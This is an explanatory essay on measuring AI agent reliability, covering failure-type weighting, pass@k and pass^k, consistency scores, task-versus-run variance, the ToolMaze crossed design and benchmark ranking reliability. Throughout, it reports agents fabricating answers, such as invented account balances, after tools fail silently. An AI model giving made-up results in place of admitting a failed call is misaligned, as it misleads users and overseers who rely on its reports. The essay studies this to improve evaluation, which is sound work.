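The 14.1% that Sethi and colleagues report gives equal weight to two signalled types of failure, at 0%, and six unsignalled ones, at 18.8% on average. But suppose that 90% of the failures in some real service are signalled:

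0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 18.8% ≈ 1.9%

The model is the same, but the rate is less than a seventh as high. The overall rate also depends on the mix of unsignalled failures. It would be 4.5% if they were all redacted values and 0.35% if they were all truncated ones. The 0% is uncertain too, and replacing it with the upper limit of 1.7% would raise the overall rate from 1.9% to about 3.4%.

These rates are also per failed call. If 1% of all calls fail, a dishonest rate of 1.9% means about one dishonest answer in 5,300 calls. A benchmark rate is therefore not a deployment rate, and Sethi and colleagues say their results don't describe how tools fail in the real world. Developers can estimate the weights from their own records, but unsignalled failures are the hardest to count because they appear there as successes.

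In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain why nobody can supply one set of weights for every agent. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Calculating it requires an operational profile, a description of the demands the system will meet. An agent has no fixed profile because it may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance.

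### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A single run of each task can't show whether the model would do the same thing again. Benchmarks with repeated runs often report two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If a model has probability p of completing a task in any one run, and the runs are independent, then for that task

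pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Two agents can each succeed in 80% of runs but have very different pass@5 and pass^5 scores. An agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 80% on both. An agent with an 80% chance of completing any task on each run scores 99.97% on pass@5 and 33% on pass^5.

Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works, but it is a poor measure of honesty because a user who receives five different account balances usually can't tell which is real. Even a low fabrication rate adds up over repeated use. A model that fabricates in 10% of runs on a task has a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five runs.

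Rabanser and colleagues, who are at Princeton University, measured consistency for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents. They tested 15 models on 165 questions from GAIA, which requires web browsing and file handling, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times. If p̂ is the share of runs that succeed on a task, its consistency score is

(2p̂ − 1)²

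A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The overall score is the average over tasks.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failure improved only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

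A bad agent can get a high consistency score. In the GAIA results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page, the most accurate agent was right 79.2% of the time and the least accurate 12.9%, but both scored 0.84 for consistency. The least accurate agent was consistent mainly because it nearly always failed. Similarly, a model that fabricates every time would get a perfect consistency score, so consistency is only useful alongside the error rate.

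With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time will still average a consistency score of 0.20, because chance alone often produces uneven splits between successes and failures. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* also describes a correction to the formula. The original version gave a score of 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, so older figures aren't comparable with current ones.

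The airline results also show how little precision repeated runs of the same tasks add. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and a consistency of 0.795. The margin on the accuracy would be about ±8 points if the 130 runs were independent, but it is about ±17 points once we account for the runs covering only 26 tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues also made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models lost little accuracy, and rewording the request affected accuracy more. These results don't contradict the studies that found frequent fabrication after tool failures. The HAL test injected faults such as timeouts and authentication errors, many of which an agent can see, and its robustness score compares accuracy with and without them. The score therefore drops by the same amount whether an agent admits that it failed or fabricates an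 answer.

### More tasks or more runs

If the aim is to estimate an average, new tasks are a better use of the budget than repeated runs. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the variation between tasks, σ_b², from the variation between runs of the same task, σ_w². For n tasks with T runs each, the variance of the average score is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

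With a fixed total of nT runs, the term on the right is constant, so only increasing n reduces the variance. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. Using 400 tasks with one run each would cut the standard error of the 100-task design by almost half.

A test with one run per task can't measure consistency. To show what accuracy leaves out, Mustahsan and colleagues use the share of variation that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). Two agents could both be right 73% of the time, but if the share is 0.66 for one and 0.30 for the other, the second is much less predictable on any given task. They found that estimates of this share settled after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks but needed at least 32 on complex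 ones, so HAL's five runs give only a rough estimate.

Run-to-run variation can be large. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested agents on four tasks, including redshift estimation, and found that 53.9% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. In 42% of the combinations of task and configuration, the agent finished in some runs but not in others.

Small improvements take many runs to confirm. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. Detecting a two-point gain took about nine runs of the whole set, and a one-point gain took about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the runs needed because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

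A team can save money by repeating only the tasks whose results vary most. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 agents that control robots, ran 19 of its 42 tasks once each and the 23 most variable ones in four different layouts each. This took 111 runs and gave a less noisy overall score than running every task three times, which would have taken 126. The team first needed several rounds of results to identify the variable tasks.

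### ToolMaze: crossing tasks with failures

A crossed design tests every combination of two or more factors. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this design in ToolMaze, which has 400 tasks at four levels of complexity, from a single chain of tools to several branches with alternative routes. Each task appears once with working tools and once with each of four failures, for 2,000 cases in total. Each failure is either signalled or unsignalled, and either temporary, so that a retry works, or permanent.

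The researchers specify in advance where each failure occurs, so every model receives the same faulty response. They also list every valid way around each failure. Among runs with a failure, the recovery rate is the share in which the agent retried successfully, found another route, or stopped because no route remained. These are the average rates, in percent, for nine models whose prompt warned that tools might fail.

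| | Temporary failure | Permanent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Signalled | 81.4 | 38.1 |
| Unsignalled | 27.7 | 17.6 |

Removing the error signal lowered recovery by 54 points for temporary failures but only 21 for permanent ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to a floor effect, since agents recovered from few permanent failures even with the signal. A benchmark that tested only permanent failures would have greatly understated how much error signals help. The main advantage of crossing factors is that it shows how the effect of one depends on the other, which separate tests of each factor can't do.

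ToolMaze also provides evidence on whether larger models will solve the problem. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 17.85 points in success with working tools, but only 4.88 points in recovery. Zhu and colleagues conclude that recovery is a distinct ability that may need its own training.

The pattern is plausible, but six models from several developers are weak evidence about size, because they also differ in training. The two Qwen3.5 models give the closest comparison. With working tools, the 397-billion-parameter model succeeded on 42.0% of tasks and the 35-billion-parameter model on 41.5%. With the standard prompt, recovery from permanent signalled failures was actually higher for the larger model, at 28.4% compared with 22.9%, but its overall success after unsignalled failures was slightly lower. The 17.85-point trend must therefore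 come mostly from differences between model families. The results do show that a high score with working tools doesn't guarantee recovery. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked, but about 6% after an unsignalled failure with no warning in the prompt.

The analysis of a crossed design must account for the repeated tasks. *Outcome Monitors* took 80 of ToolMaze's harder cases and ran each one with and without alerts on four models. Because the 640 runs covered only 80 tasks, the study compared paired runs and kept all the results for a task together when resampling.

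### The best case for each design

Depth is most useful to a developer who already knows that a model fails and wants to fix it. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) told agents that had failed a task what was wrong with the tools. These agents then did better than agents that only received extra reasoning steps, which suggests that their main difficulty was diagnosing the problem rather than responding to it. Testing a longer list of faults would have shown more failures without revealing this difficulty.

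Testing in depth covers few tasks because each one needs a reference answer at every level. The team therefore learns little about how the model would behave with other tools. Extra questions or hints can also change the behaviour being tested.

Breadth is most useful when a model's behaviour depends heavily on its circumstances. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, the type of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, while the choice of model explained 3.8%. Testing all four models on only one fault would have missed the larger factor. However, the comparison depends on which faults and models the researchers chose, and the two factors together leave about 90% of the variation unexplained.

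Better evidence comes from Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, who analysed results from nine HAL benchmarks. They define the reliability of a ranking as

lasting differences between models / (lasting differences between models + error)

where both quantities are variances. Some of the error comes from models that happen to suit a particular benchmark, and adding similar tasks to that benchmark doesn't reduce it. Even an unlimited number of such tasks would raise a benchmark's reliability by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75.

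Running a few tasks from each of many benchmarks could also be cheaper. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. These projections exclude the cost of setting up a new benchmark. They also concern task success, not hallucination, although the same reasoning applies to any score that varies between sets of tools.

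The value of breadth depends on what the developer wants to know. Hardy and colleagues found that single benchmarks ranked combinations of model and harness very reliably, with reliability scores of 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models, regardless of harness, scored only 0.148 to 0.841. A company choosing between two finished products for one job may therefore need to test little beyond the conditions of that job.

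Crossing depth with breadth is worthwhile when a developer suspects that different conditions make the model fail at different steps. For example, a model might fail to detect a redacted value, but detect a missing field and then invent a way around it. The number of runs grows quickly, however. Kaynar and colleagues had only 30 tasks, but testing them with every compatible fault, three times each, took 525 runs per model, plus 90 without faults. Each additional prompt they tested on the full set took another 615 runs per model.

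A team with 600 responses can limit this cost by starting with a small crossed test, such as 20 tasks in six conditions, and using the results to divide the remaining 480. For an estimate of the rate in deployment, the standard rule gives each condition a number of tasks proportional to

w_c × √[r_c(1 − r_c)]

*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) notes that this kind of rule requires estimating the variation in advance, from a pilot or earlier records. A pilot with no errors in a condition needs care, because entering an error rate of zero would assign no further tasks to that condition.

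The rule can also assign most of the tasks to the group with the lower dishonest rate. Suppose again that 90% of failures are signalled, and that the dishonest rate is 1% for those and 18.8% for the rest. The team should spend about 70% of its remaining tasks on signalled failures, because they are so common that a small error in their rate has a large effect on the total. If the team instead wants to find and fix the model's worst behaviour, it should spend most of its remaining tasks on unsignalled failures.
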